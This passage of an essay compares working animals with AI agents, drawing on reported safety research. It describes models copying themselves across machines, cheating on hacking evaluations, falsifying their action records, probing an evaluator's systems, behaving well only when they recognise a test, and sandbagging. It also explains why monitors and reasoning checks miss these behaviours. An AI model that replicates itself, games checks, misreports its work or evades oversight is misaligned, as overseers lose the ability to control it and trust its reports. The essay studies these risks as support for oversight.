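| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | A Qwen model |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | A Qwen model |
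| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | Itself |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | Itself |

In another test, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to a Qwen model on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

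This was much easier than spreading on the open internet would be. Each target had a single, fairly simple weakness and no other defences, and each already had the expensive processors that a large model needs. The agents had also been ordered to copy themselves. Air and colleagues measured only the ability to replicate, which they distinguish from the tendency to do so. They cite earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves without such an order, for example after learning that they would be replaced.

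In a rough calculation, a copy that makes n attempts to replicate before somebody shuts it down, each with probability p of success, leaves np new copies on average. The population dies out if np stays below 1. In another series of tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded 6% of the time at the third machine in a chain. At that rate a copy would need at least 17 attempts to replace itself, compared with about three at 33%. Well-defended machines would make p far lower, and defenders could reduce n by finding copies quickly.

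AI copies depend on scarce hardware, a weakness that bees and pigs don't share. A pig can live on acorns and farm crops, but a large model needs machines that somebody owns, powers and pays for, and the owner may notice that they are in use. However, unlike a foal, a copied agent has all the skills of the original from the moment it starts.

In one sense, some models have already left their makers' control. When a company publishes a model's internal numbers (its weights), anyone can download and run the model, and the company can't recall it. AISI reports that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and that the developer can't repair faults in copies it no longer hosts. Refusals matter here because the larger Qwen model refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs in Air's experiment. Publishing a model resembles the removal of Kerr's screens, except that the company releases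 the model on purpose.

### Whether cleverer animals were harder to control

If ability made animals harder to control, apes should have been among the hardest to work with. Some evidence supports this. Trainers in film and television usually stopped using chimpanzees before they were fully grown, because adults are strong and can turn violent. In 2009 a chimpanzee that had lived in a Connecticut home since infancy blinded and disfigured a friend of its owner. In 1968 an orangutan called Fu Manchu kept getting out at the zoo in Omaha. Keepers eventually found that he was opening a door with a piece of wire, which he hid in his mouth between escapes.

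Orcas are also clever, and they learned elaborate routines by operant training. Captive orcas have killed four people since 1991, and one male, Tilikum, was involved in three of the deaths. No wild orca is confirmed to have killed anyone.

Monkeys have done useful work, though often under heavy restraint. In Thailand and Malaysia, macaques on long ropes climb palms and pick coconuts much faster than people can. Some owners pull out the macaques' canine teeth to make their bites less dangerous. In the 1880s, a disabled South African signalman reportedly taught a baboon named Jack to work the railway signals, and Jack is said to have worked them for nine years without a mistake.

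This is very weak evidence that cleverness caused the trouble. People have bred dogs for docility, but not apes, monkeys or orcas. Chimpanzees and orcas are also far stronger than their keepers, and captive orcas live in tanks very unlike the sea. People remember attacks and ingenious escapes, but rarely hear about a dull animal that got out through a broken fence. Other comparisons point the opposite way. Border collies learn quickly and are easy to direct, while cattle, which are not known for their intelligence, kill several people in Britain in a typical year.

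Only Fu Manchu's escapes clearly depended on ability. He used a wire and kept it hidden, so his keepers couldn't fix the problem until they found it. Ability probably affects whether an ordinary lock will stop an animal more than whether the animal wants to get out.

Researchers can study the question more directly in AI systems. AISI gave five models a set of hacking tasks with clear rules and recorded how often they tried to cheat, with 475 runs for each model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these results:

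| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that how a company trains its models matters a great deal. Cheating doesn't steadily rise or fall across versions of the three OpenAI models. This is mildly reassuring, but all five models tested were among the leading models of their time, so the comparison covers a narrow range of ability. The rates are also minimums, since the automatic monitor may have missed some attempts. If more capable models hid their cheating better, cheating could increase without the measured rates rising.

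One model also attempted a kind of escape during the tests. Its task was unsolvable because AISI had set it up wrongly. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the model ran code on an outside service and tried to reach AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no harm, but AISI said it could have worked against less secure systems. As with Fu Manchu, the level of security needed depended on the model's ability.

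### An agent that understands the rules

Language should make an AI agent easier to direct than an animal. A shepherd needs months to teach a dog a handful of whistles, whereas a user can give an agent a new rule in one sentence. But an agent may understand a rule and still not obey it. The agents in the July attack had clear instructions to use only one permitted method, and they discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it.

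The agents had also read a research paper about the test they were taking. They concluded from it that the grader would inspect the record of their actions, so many of them looked for ways to falsify that record. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and the alterations all appeared to be small trials. The agents were wrong about the inspection, which OpenAI had never set up.

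AI agents can use language, so people can ask them what they did, but in AISI's tests the models admitted to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Reading the reasoning that models write down as they work didn't solve the problem either, because some models wrote almost nothing about the steps that broke the rules. Others reasoned about whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway.

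The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts, finds that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic says its own models do this in some scenarios. Anthropic adds that the models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

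Suppose a model breaks the rules in a share m of real tasks. It recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see it misbehave at a rate of:

(1 − r) × m

If m is 10% and r is 80%, the testers will see a rate of 2%, the same as for a model that never recognises a test and breaks the rules 2% of the time. More tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two models. The testers would have to make the tests harder to recognise, which Anthropic has been trying to do by basing some of its tests on transcripts of real work inside the company.

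If a dog steals food only when nobody is in the room, its owner can catch it with a hidden camera. An AI model is harder to fool because it can recognise a test from details that the test's designers overlooked, such as an implausible company name, and it may do so even when the test is unlike anything it has seen before.

A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. As of its trends report, AISI hadn't caught any model sandbagging intentionally in its test runs. This is somewhat reassuring, but successful sandbagging is hard to detect.

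AI systems now also exceed human experts at some tasks. According to the International AI Safety Report, leading systems did better than experts with doctorates on science benchmarks in 2025, though they still failed at some tasks that look simple. AISI asked models how to fix laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. A model first beat human experts at this in mid-2024, and by the time of the trends report every leading model AISI tested could. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

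Every useful working animal was better than its keeper at something, so the keeper needed to be able to check the result. A shepherd can't outrun a dog but can see whether the sheep are in the pen. Checking is harder for a handler who can't smell explosives, which is one reason false alerts are so common, but somebody can still open the bag. With AI, a specialist may need weeks to check a system's advice on a failed experiment, and some of its work may be too hard for anyone available to check. AISI warns that cheating is especially dangerous in fields where work is hard to check, including AI safety research.

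### Advantages that animal keepers never had

Developers can repeat a test on an AI model as often as they can afford to. The security agency whose dogs missed 13 kilograms of explosive had only seven dogs to retest, and the dogs learned from each trial, so no two trials were quite the same. AISI ran each model 475 times, and a developer can start every run from the same saved state so that the model doesn't remember earlier runs.

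More test runs can rule out rarer failures. If n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This limit is about 0.6% after 475 clean runs and 0.03% after 10,000. With seven dogs, the limit calculated exactly is about 35%, which is far too high to be useful. But the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test, and it means little if the model detects that it is being tested.

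Copying also makes it possible to find out what caused a failure. Nobody ever learned what frightened the horses in *Mirvahedy*, and nobody could have repeated that night with the same horses and one thing changed. A developer can put identical copies of a model in the same situation with one detail changed. The similarity that makes this test possible also makes copies fail together, but it lets a developer correct a fault in every copy the company runs, while a dog trainer has to retrain each dog.

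AI agents also leave better records than working animals. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They traced a sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that the agents in those transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The records had gaps, and the agents had tampered with a few of them, but historians have no comparable records for working elephants.

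Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as it works. AISI has tested probes, which are small programs trained to recognise the internal signs of sandbagging. The probes worked well on small models, for both easy and hard tasks, whereas monitors that used only the model's output and written reasoning did worse as the tasks got harder. When AISI moved to a larger model and a more complex task, the probe also became less accurate. Probes aren't yet a dependable warning, but they are still an advance, since a mahout had to judge an elephant's mood from its ears and voice.

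Finally, a company can stop an AI model without destroying it. A Carthaginian driver who used his chisel killed the elephant. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. A developer can also go back to an earlier version if further training has made a model worse, whereas nobody can restore a frightened horse to its earlier temperament. Stopping a model works only if the company controls every copy, so it would fail for a published model or one that had copied itself elsewhere.

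Some of these advantages may shrink as models change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found many weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A developer who relies on reading an agent's reasoning will have to check, with each new model, that the reasoning still reveals what the agent is doing.
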